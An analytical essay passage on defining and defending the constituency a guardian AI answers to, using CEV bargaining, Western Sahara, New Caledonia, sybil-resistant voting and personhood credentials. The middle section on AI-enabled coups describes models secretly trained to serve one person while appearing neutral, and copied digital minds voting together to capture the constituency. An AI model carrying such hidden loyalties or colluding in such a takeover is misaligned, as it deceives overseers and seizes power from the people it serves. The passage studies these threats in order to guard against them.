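A faction may need very few votes if the AI settles disagreements by bargaining. In one version of Yudkowsky's idealised judgment, every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must negotiate as if the AI would pick one vote at random to decide the outcome. The AI never holds this lottery, but the assumption gives minorities some bargaining power. Without it, even a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

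Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* shows how a hostile minority could exploit this arrangement ("CEV" is short for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for his proposal). In its example, a tiny number of fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates must act as if the fanatics might win the lottery, so they will accept the certainty of a lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the worst one. Almost everyone then votes for the lesser punishment, which can still be horrific as long as a very capable AI could devise something far worse.

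In Arbital's version of the problem, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 to each ordinary person and getting nothing is worth 0, hell is worth −100. If ordinary people expect a good future whenever one of them wins, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give the hostile 1% all the world's resources in return for being left alone.

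More generally, if a share *p* of the members are hostile and can do *H* times as much harm as others can do good, the lottery is worse than nothing when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *H*). In a group of five with one hostile member, this happens whenever *H* is above 4. If *H* were 1,000, a hostile share of about one in 1,000 could extract almost everything.

The fanatics want the worst outcome and aren't bluffing, so their delegates represent them correctly by voting for it unless they get a better offer. Cederborg assumes that every delegate is perfect, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI misunderstanding anyone. The assumption is meant to show that the procedure fails even when each part works as intended.

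Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He wrote that it was more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator, the person the lottery would put in charge, as the starting point for negotiations. He also argued that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

This weakness could let a faction gain from padding a constituency with far fewer minds. In the 30-year case, with *H* at 100, adding three hostile minds to the 200 persons makes the lottery worse than nothing for everyone else, whereas the faction would need to add 41 loyal minds to win an ordinary majority. The faction might even design the three minds to want universal suffering more than anything except the faction's own victory. The minds' delegates would then offer to drop the threat if everyone else agreed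 to the faction's plan.

Cederborg proposes a change that would remove the fanatics' threat. The AI would ignore any preference about a person unless it was a concern for that person's wellbeing or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would ignore a fanatic's wish to punish Steve, because Steve wouldn't approve.

The rule needs a definition of which preferences are "about" Steve. For example, a neighbour who wants to dump poison in a river may never think about Steve, who drinks from it. The rule also protects only the individuals whose wishes the AI already follows. If digital minds were outside that group, a sadist could still ask the AI to create some and torment them, and the rule would give them no right to object. Cederborg's change therefore reduces the power of hostile members but makes it more important to decide correctly who is a member.

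Majority voting, which the council in the running example uses, avoids this problem. But in any negotiation where failure to agree leads to a bad result, the members who can best tolerate that result have an advantage. If the guardian stopped working whenever the council reached deadlock, digital minds immune to the virus could demand a great deal from humans during a pandemic.

### Disputing or controlling the register

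The people of Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony in north-west Africa, have waited more than three decades for a vote on its future. Spain withdrew in 1976, and Morocco and the Polisario Front, an independence movement, fought over the territory. In 1988 both sides accepted a United Nations plan for a referendum on whether to become independent or join Morocco. As *Keeping it Secret* explains, UN officials were to identify eligible voters using Spain's 1974 census.

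That census had counted about 74,000 people. According to Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, Morocco submitted thousands of names that were not in it, and the Polisario rejected them. The UN insisted that the number of voters should not exceed 100,000. In 1998 a Moroccan delegation claimed that between 220,000 and 240,000 people belonged on the lists and accused the Polisario of obstructing the plan.

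According to MINURSO's *History*, the UN mission in Western Sahara tried to settle who could vote in the referendum by assessing applicants one at a time. The process began in August 1994, stopped in May 1996 because the parties disagreed, and resumed in December 1997. The first part of the provisional voter list, published in July 1999, accepted 84,251 of 147,249 applicants. Within six weeks the mission received 79,000 appeals. It had rejected only about 63,000 people, so some appeals must have been repeats or come from people who hadn't been rejected.

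The largest dispute was about three tribal groupings. Of the 51,220 people from these groups who presented themselves, the mission accepted 2,130, or about 4%. Across both parts of the list, it accepted 86,381 of 198,469 applicants, or 44%. The choice between the narrower and wider definitions could easily have decided the referendum, which helps explain why neither side would give way.

The UN had finished identifying voters by the end of 1999, but the parties still disagreed about appeals and refugees' return, and the referendum never took place. Morocco controlled most of the territory throughout, so each year without a referendum left it in charge. On 30 October 2026, the Security Council failed to agree to keep the mission. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that a US draft won 11 votes but Russia vetoed it. A Russian draft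 that would have extended the mission unchanged for a year won only three.

The US draft would have based negotiations on a Moroccan plan for autonomy. It would also have removed the word "referendum" from the mission's name, according to allAfrica's *U.S. and Russia Block Competing UN Resolutions On Western Sahara*. US ambassador Mike Waltz complained that Russia was defending a vote for which the UN had made no preparations in decades. The mission's mandate ended the next day. In allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres maintains that the people of the territory still have an inalienable right to self-determination. However, there is no agreed electorate through which they could exercise it.

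Disputing a register takes much less work than resolving the dispute. If each of the 79,000 appeals had taken an hour to hear, one official working 2,000 hours a year would have needed almost 40 years to hear them all. Digital minds could submit millions of appeals in an afternoon, and many of those appeals might be genuine.

As with Jefferson's expiring laws, who benefits from the delay depends on what happens by default. The current council gains if existing orders stay in force, and its opponents gain if its authority lapses. An AI could avoid rewarding either side only if its interim powers suited neither, which would be hard to arrange in advance.

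A faction that controls the register can change who is counted as a member without a public dispute. It can admit its own supporters quickly, lose its opponents' applications, or ask some groups for documents they are unlikely to have. In Kansas, the Missourians replaced the election judges and took the poll-books from them by force. For digital minds, the only complete record of which programs are running may belong to the company that hosts them. Even honest officials would then have to rely on the company's own records to verify the minds it hosts, unless they had an independent way to check identity.

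### Choosing when to vote

A faction that doesn't control membership may still benefit if it can choose the date of a decision. In 1864, Republicans in Washington wanted Nevada to become a state in time to support Abraham Lincoln's re-election. Nevada's officials telegraphed the entire state constitution to Washington, and Nevada joined the Union on 31 October, eight days before the vote. Lincoln won easily and did not need Nevada's electors, but they could have decided a closer election.

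Timing could matter more for a guardian AI, because some of its orders would be hard to reverse. Suppose the 90 digital minds in the 30-year case are due to join the 110 humans over several months. The council holds the vote before the eighteenth joins, while the inspections still have a majority, and the new rule includes a clause requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal it. When all 90 have joined, 120 of the 200 members oppose the inspections. The inspections continue because 60% is less than the two-thirds needed for repeal.

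Opponents could use the same method by delaying the vote until enough digital minds had joined. Neither side has to deceive or pay anyone, or break a rule. The advantage belongs to whoever sets the agenda, perhaps a committee or a chair whose election attracted little attention.

Delay alone can also change an electorate. Anyone who was an adult in the 1974 census of Western Sahara would be about 70 or older in 2026. Their children and grandchildren may have a good claim to vote in their place, but for each claim officials must verify a family history that many refugees can't document.

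A council may vote early in good faith. It may face an emergency, or have good reason to think that a faction is bringing in the newcomers to win. In Kansas, for example, a vote one day earlier would have protected the residents. The 30-year case is more troubling because the council knows that the digital minds have already qualified for membership, and it uses its last weeks without them to bind them for decades.

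### Who is best placed today

No country lets digital minds vote, so nobody can yet win an election by making copies of them. If that changed, the companies that design the minds and own the computers they run on would have an enormous advantage. They could create members without transporting anyone and influence what those members wanted. They could also pause opponents on polling day. If a vote counted only those who took part, pausing 41 of the 120 opponents in the 30-year case would let the 80 supporters win by one vote, and the company could restart the 41 the next morning. (Only 70 of the opponents are digital, but that is more than enough.)

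Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) study a more direct route to power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that AI could let a small group take over even an established democracy, and identify three main reasons:

- **Replacing people who might refuse.** Leaders who seize power today need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They could instead use AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
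- **Secret loyalties.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to appear neutral while serving one person. If that model helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, including those best at strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on control of governments and armies, but each of these advantages would also help a faction capture the guardian's constituency. A secret loyalty would be especially useful. Forty-one digital minds could spend years as ordinary members with different jobs and opinions, then vote together on the one decision their maker cared about. Every step of the takeover could be lawful, so an AI instructed to resist coups might not recognise it as one.

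Governments and employees can constrain companies. A government can regulate or seize a data centre, and it has police and soldiers to enforce its orders. Employees can refuse to take part in a project or tell the public about it, but this protection weakens as AI systems do more of the engineering, since a secret project would need fewer people.

Governments could become a threat themselves. Davidson and colleagues also consider heads of state, who might order a company to give them exclusive access or might replace their officials with loyal AI systems. A government that controlled both the hardware and the law on personhood could create AI supporters and then admit them as members.

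The Missourians needed thousands of men to capture the Kansas legislature, and Cutler reports that they boasted about it. People throughout the territory knew about it by the next day, and the congressional committee could take sworn testimony. By contrast, a company could create a few dozen loyal minds with a handful of staff, and most of the evidence would be on its own servers.

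## Rules for changing who counts without handing over control

A council could try to stop factions from steering its constituency by making membership harder to change. But a rule strict enough to keep out a faction's recruits will probably also keep out people with a good claim to a vote, and the existing members benefit either way. New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, has had one of the strictest rules of this kind since 2007.

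### New Caledonia's frozen electorate

France took New Caledonia in 1853. According to The Straits Times' *Voting begins in delayed New Caledonia provincial elections*, about 270,000 people live there, of whom 41% are Kanak, the indigenous people, and 24% are of European origin. In 1972 French prime minister Pierre Messmer wrote that large-scale immigration of French citizens would avert the danger of indigenous nationalism by shifting the balance between the communities. Kanak leaders therefore had good reason to see the electoral roll as part of the dispute over independence.

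After violent conflict in New Caledonia in the 1980s, the French government and parties on both sides signed the Nouméa Accord in 1998. It promised a gradual transfer of powers and up to three referendums on independence. It also let only long-standing residents vote in provincial elections, which determine the territory's Congress and government. In 1999, France's Constitutional Council interpreted this to include anyone with ten years' residence, whenever they had arrived. A constitutional amendment in 2007 imposed a narrower reading, under which only people who had settled there by 1998 could qualify. Under that reading, someone who arrived in 1999 could never vote in these elections, however long they stayed.

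According to Boursorama's *Provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, the original voters' descendants could join the roll, so the freeze resembled a fixed list with inheritable places. Even so, the excluded share of the territory's voters in French national elections rose from about 7% in 1999 to about 19% in 2023.

The referendums used a separate restricted roll. Independence won 43% of the vote in 2018 and 47% in 2020. The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, asked France to postpone the third vote because Kanak communities were mourning Covid-19 deaths. France went ahead in December 2021. Most supporters of independence stayed away, and 96.5% of voters rejected independence on a turnout of 44%. The FLNKS still disputes that result, so agreeing on a roll in advance did not guarantee that both sides would accept the outcome.

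In 2024, the French government proposed admitting anyone with ten years' residence to New Caledonia's provincial electoral roll, which would have added about 25,000 voters. Riots broke out in May as the National Assembly debated the bill. *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* (Decloitre, 2026) reports 14 deaths, more than €2 billion in damage and a fall of about 13.5% in the territory's output. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the bill the next month.

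In July 2025, negotiators tried a broader settlement, the Bougival accord, which would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality alongside the French one, and reopened the roll more widely. The FLNKS rejected the accord, and DNC's *Le Palika et l’UNI à la peine* notes that the National Assembly voted it down on 2 April 2026.

France had by then postponed the provincial elections three times. According to a report by the French Sénat (2026), the Constitutional Council had ruled out any delay beyond 28 June. In May, the French parliament therefore made a narrower change, admitting about 10,500 people born in New Caledonia whom the freeze had excluded. It refused to admit about 1,700 spouses of voters.

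The Sénat records that the territory's Congress supported the change. The Constitutional Council approved it, partly because birth in the territory is a sign of lasting settlement. Emmanuel Tjibaou, an FLNKS member of the National Assembly, objected that the roll should not change without the agreement of "the colonised people" and a comprehensive settlement. He seems to have objected mainly to the procedure, since he told an Assemblée nationale committee, according to its minutes, that the FLNKS had already accepted the proposal to admit this group.

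Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026) puts the final roll at 192,584, up from about 169,000 in 2019. More than half of that increase presumably came from voters' children turning 18. The new Congress chose a government on 31 July, and DNC's *[ÉDITO] Un accroc pour commencer* reports that the FLNKS complained the majority had shut it out. At the end of August, a moderate independence party that had signed the Bougival accord concluded that the accord was over, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026).

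The dispute has now moved into French presidential politics. Entrevue's *Le FLNKS défend l’autodétermination kanak à travers son appui à Jean-Luc Mélenchon* reports that the FLNKS endorsed Mélenchon, whose programme promises independence on 1 January 2028. DNC's *La ministre répond à Emmanuel Tjibaou* reports that the overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, told the National Assembly on 24 November 2026 that she had no mandate to organise a break with France. She said she would respect local politicians' choice not to resume talks before the president's term ends in 2027, but Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reports that she also proposed changes to the law on the territory's institutions.

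The freeze has done what its supporters wanted, since no French government can now win a provincial election by encouraging migration. But it also denies a vote to people who have built their lives in New Caledonia. Conflits' *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), which is hostile to the freeze, estimates that it still excludes almost three times as many settled residents as the 2026 law admitted. A small change with local support went through, while a larger one without that support led to riots. It is hard to tell whether the size or the support made the difference, and France had also sent about 2,400 officers to the islands for the election.

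A guardian AI's council could face similar pressure if it froze its constituency. If the freeze let descendants inherit membership, digital minds might still be able to add members by copying themselves, should a court decide that copies are descendants.

### Waiting periods

The 2024 bill would have replaced permanent exclusion with a waiting period. Even a one-month wait would have stopped most of the Missourians in Kansas, but Oregon's 20 days did not deter a commune that could feed its recruits for that long. Waiting periods therefore work best against factions that can't afford to keep their recruits there until the wait ends.

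The share of people excluded by a waiting period depends on how fast the population grows. This example assumes that all growth comes from newcomers and that nobody dies or leaves. If the population grows at a yearly rate *g*, a wait of *w* years excludes a share of 1 − (1 + *g*)^−*w*. At 2% growth, a ten-year wait excludes 18%. If digital minds double the population every year, the same wait excludes 99.9%, and each voter helps govern about a thousand people who have no vote.

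The people waiting also cannot stop existing members from lengthening the wait. A fairer rule would set each newcomer's voting date when they arrive and prevent the council from changing it. It could also bar the council from passing rules that newcomers could not repeal once they gained the vote.

### Separate majorities of founders and newcomers

Founders could admit newcomers but keep a collective veto. Suppose 250 newcomers have joined 100 founders, and any new order to the guardian AI needs majorities of both the founders and all 350 members. Fifty-one founders, or 14.6% of the members, can then block a proposal that the other 299 support. (Fifty are enough if a tie counts as a defeat.) As founders die, fewer people hold the veto. When 11 are left, six of them can block a proposal that the other 255 members support.

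A veto can still make founders more willing to share power. In the example of groups D and E, the founders could have admitted D safely if a later vote on E had also needed a founders' majority. But the same veto would have kept E's 200 members out for as long as most founders opposed them.

Cyprus tried something similar in its 1960 constitution, which gave Greek Cypriots 35 of the 50 seats in parliament and Turkish Cypriots 15. Tax laws needed a majority of each group's voting members, so eight Turkish Cypriot members, 16% of the house, could block one. In December 1961 the Turkish Cypriots did so to press the government to keep other promises in the constitution. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed abolishing the separate majorities, along with other changes that Turkish Cypriots saw as an attack on their position. Fighting broke out within a month. The veto was only one cause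 of the conflict, but it had let a minority stop the government from raising taxes because of an unrelated complaint.

A narrower veto would reduce this danger. Founders could be allowed to block their own expulsion but not routine orders to the guardian. Or they could be allowed to delay decisions, as Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year. Either power should probably end on a fixed date, since founders with very long lives could otherwise keep it for centuries.

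### Caps on a group's total vote

A cap gives newcomers a vote but limits their combined weight. In the 30-year case, suppose digital minds may hold at most one-third of the total vote. The 110 humans have one vote each, so the 90 digital minds share 55 votes, or about 0.61 each. Even if all the digital minds agreed, they would need the support of at least 28 humans to win a vote, however many copies they made.

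The cap does not stop a faction from copying minds to gain control of the digital minds' share. At the start, 60 humans and 20 of the 90 digital minds support unannounced inspections, which gives the proposal about 72 of the 165 votes. If 29 more digital supporters join, supporters hold 41% of the digital vote and the proposal passes. Without a cap, the faction would need 41 more supporters. The cap makes its task easier because it also reduces the weight of the 70 digital opponents.

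Caps also require officials to sort members into groups and decide how much weight each group deserves. Lebanon's experience suggests that these decisions can soon become difficult to change. From 1943, its leaders divided parliamentary seats between Christians and Muslims in a ratio of six to five, based on a 1932 census. Lebanon has not held an official census since then, largely because a new count could challenge the division of power. The ratio became equal after the 1989 agreement that helped end the civil war, without a new census.

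Seats based on territory can limit a group's voting power without classifying individuals. New Caledonia's South province has 66% of the registered provincial voters, according to figures in Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, but only 32 of the 54 seats in Congress, or 59%. This gives extra weight to the other two provinces, where most people are Kanak, though it also under-represents Kanak voters in the South. Territorial seats would not work for digital minds, which could move to an over-represented district in seconds.

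### Proving that each voter is a distinct person

All these rules depend on an honest count. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019), Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon ask how a community can vote safely when it can't remove every fake or duplicate identity, or "sybil". They want a voting rule that provides safety, meaning that sybils can't change the status quo against the wishes of the genuine members, and liveness, meaning that genuine members can change it even when sybils object.

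Suppose *N* members all vote, and a share *σ* of them are fake. The worst case for safety is that every fake supports the proposal. To be sure that most genuine members support it too, the threshold has to cover all the fakes plus half of everyone else:

*σN* + (1 − *σ*)*N*/2 = (1 + *σ*)*N*/2

The proposal must therefore win more than (1 + *σ*)/2 of the vote. In the 30-year case, a faction made 41 copies and won with 121 of 241 votes. If those copies count as fakes, *σ* is 17%, and the proposal needs more than 141 votes, so it fails.

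Liveness fails once fakes reach one-third of the total. With 100 fakes among 300 members, a proposal needs more than 200 votes, so the 200 genuine members can't pass it even if they all agree. An opponent could use fakes to block change without winning a vote. Below that level, the rule still favours existing policy. If 105 of the 200 genuine members wanted to end the inspections and the 41 copies opposed them, the inspections would continue.

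The community also needs an upper estimate of *σ*. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon later worked with Reshef Meir on the case where some genuine members don't vote, which increases the fakes' share of the votes cast. Their rule compensates by adding virtual votes for the status quo, so low turnout makes change harder. The three have also studied communities that grow through members vouching for one another. This can keep the share of fakes small if genuine members rarely vouch for them, but it favours people who already have friends in the community.

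Another approach is to stop fakes from registering. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) propose *Personhood credentials*, which let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks applicants and gives each at most one credential. Cryptography then gives the holder a different pseudonym for each service. A voting site could reject a second vote from the same credential, but neither the site nor the issuer could link the vote to the holder's other activity. The scheme works only if AI systems can neither pass as people in person nor break modern cryptography.

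Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access. In an election, however, a person with credentials from three issuers could vote three times. To prevent this, the issuers would have to compare their records, which weakens privacy, or the council would have to rely on one issuer, which could then exclude people by refusing to register them.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, has tried to verify on a large scale that each account belongs to a different person by scanning people's irises. In 2023, the news site CoinDesk reported a black market in China for accounts that people in other countries had verified. A unique iris proves that an account once belonged to a distinct person, but not that the same person is using it now or choosing freely. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court found that the project had not obtained valid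 consent and ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country.

Personhood credentials, which show that the holder isn't an AI, would protect a human electorate from digital impostors. But they would also exclude digital minds that the council had lawfully admitted. Those voters would need a different credential, perhaps one that tied each running mind to audited hardware. Officials would still need a rule for counting copies before they could decide how many credentials to issue.

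### Limits on creating minds

A council could avoid many of these counting problems by limiting how many digital minds anyone may create. Shulman and Bostrom think that without such limits, equal treatment would be very hard to sustain, since a universal basic income might soon run out of money. The limit would also have to be fair to existing digital minds. If humans could have children freely and digital minds could not reproduce at all, the humans would be using the rule to protect their own majority. Letting both groups grow at the same yearly rate seems fairer, although it would preserve whatever balance existed when the rule began.

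A limit on population growth works only if nearly everyone enforces it. Suppose a tenth of all minds live in a settlement whose population grows by 20% a year, while everyone else accepts a limit of 1%. The settlement would hold a majority after about 13 years. The rest of the world would then have to break its promise of equal votes, accept the new majority, or force the settlement to stop growing, perhaps by using the guardian.

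Officials also need a plan for minds that someone creates illegally. Deleting them might be murder, while giving them all an immediate vote would reward the maker. It seems better to protect the minds' welfare, delay their votes and put most of the penalty on the maker. However, none of this deters a faction that expects to win control of the courts.

### Separating benefits from votes

If people keep what they need even after losing a vote, they have less reason to fear newcomers. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that are far more efficient at turning resources into wellbeing:

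- Humans get everything.
- Digital minds get everything.
- Digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing, the third option is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest that most humans might also find it at least 90% as good as having everything, because digital workers could make the economy much larger. If output grew to a million times its present level, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what humanity produces now. But if output grew by a factor of less than 10,000, the human share would be smaller than today's economy.

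Dividing resources between the two groups also avoids a problem with equal payments to individuals. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. As digital minds multiplied, an equal payment to everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive. A reserved share for humans would prevent that, even if they had few votes. In later work, Bostrom and Shulman suggest there is also a weaker case for leaving present-day humanity with something like 10% of accessible resources. That is a thousand times more than 0.01%, so the smaller figure is better read as an illustration than as a recommendation.

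Guarantees like this could make membership easier to extend. The D-only founder in the earlier example, who discounted each year by 3%, would admit D only if she expected at least 37 years to pass before E followed. If guaranteed benefits cut her yearly loss under the enlarged body from 2 points to half a point, a 14-year wait would be enough.

The division becomes hard to enforce once digital minds control the government. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the division. They ask whether it would be wrong to engineer new minds' preferences this way. The result would look a lot like engineered consent, even if the purpose were to protect a minority.

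Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it. In the second arrangement, the side better able to hide a flaw doesn't design the system. But humans might not be able to design one that more capable minds would accept. A permanent treaty also fits poorly with Bostrom and Shulman's advice to avoid making too many specific permanent choices early.

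Some disputes can't be settled by dividing resources. The agreements of 1988 and 1998 directed money towards the mainly Kanak provinces of New Caledonia, but the electoral roll remained contentious because many Kanak wanted self-government as well as investment. Similarly, a settler on Mars with a guaranteed income could still object to surprise inspections, and the guardian would still need to know whose instructions to follow.

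### Acting while the principal is in dispute

When rival councils both have a plausible claim, a developer could tell the guardian AI to take only reversible actions that every plausible constituency accepts. In the 30-year case, the inspection proposal has a majority under three of the four descriptions of the constituency, but only 40% support if all living persons count, so the guardian would not begin the inspections. If a majority under every description supported inspections with a day's notice, the guardian could carry those out instead.

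A faction that packs one constituency with supporters still can't get a new order through, because the other constituencies must also agree. A wrong decision about membership does less lasting damage if the guardian can undo what it did in the meantime.

Governments already follow a looser version of this rule. After its 2010 election, Belgium went 541 days without a new government. A caretaker cabinet handled routine and urgent business and avoided major new policies. It still sent fighter jets to the military operation in Libya in 2011, after parliament backed the mission almost unanimously. But the Belgian parties agreed on who was Belgian, even though they disagreed about who should govern, so everyone accepted parliament's vote.

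The AI would need a way to measure reversibility. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise an AI for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Their simple simulations include a box that the AI can push into a corner and then can't get out. A guardian's actions are harder to classify, because it can end a quarantine but can't give people back the weeks they spent indoors.

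Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Suppose a disease has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days. If rival councils take 30 days to agree on a quarantine, about 100,000 people will have caught the disease by then. A guardian that waited for them to agree would allow deaths rather than impose a quarantine it could lift at any time.

The obvious remedy is an exception for emergencies, with standing orders that all sides approve before a dispute begins. The orders might let the guardian close a laboratory for 14 days if independent sensors detect a specific pathogen. The exception must be narrow because a council that could declare emergencies freely could use them to escape the rule. The orders also need a way to extend the closure if the danger remains. If every claimant had to approve an extension, one of them could still block it and let the outbreak spread.

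A group planning an attack could exploit the same veto by announcing a rival council, falsely claiming to speak for thousands of dormant digital minds, and objecting to everything the guardian proposed. The guardian might need months to disprove the claim. Even honest claimants could cause paralysis if there were enough of them. If each had a 90% chance of accepting a sensible action, and their decisions were independent, all of them would accept it about 35% of the time with 10 claimants and about 4% of the time with 30.

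The AI could ignore any claimant it thought had less than a 5% chance of being legitimate, but then it would be judging legitimacy for itself. Also, if 25 claimants were equally credible and exactly one was legitimate, each would have a 4% chance, and the AI would ignore them all. Requiring claimants to identify their members would help, since the AI could then combine rival councils that claimed the same people. But people in hiding or under their owner's control might be unable to identify themselves safely.

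Delay can also suit whoever is already in charge, as in Western Sahara. Three postponements of New Caledonia's elections kept politicians with five-year terms in office for seven years.

It would help to have a court choose between the claimants by a fixed date, with the old orders lapsing gradually until it ruled. The protections against catastrophe would have to lapse last. This would work only if the rival groups had accepted the court and its judges before the dispute. A population that appeared later, such as the first digital minds, would have had no part in choosing the judges.
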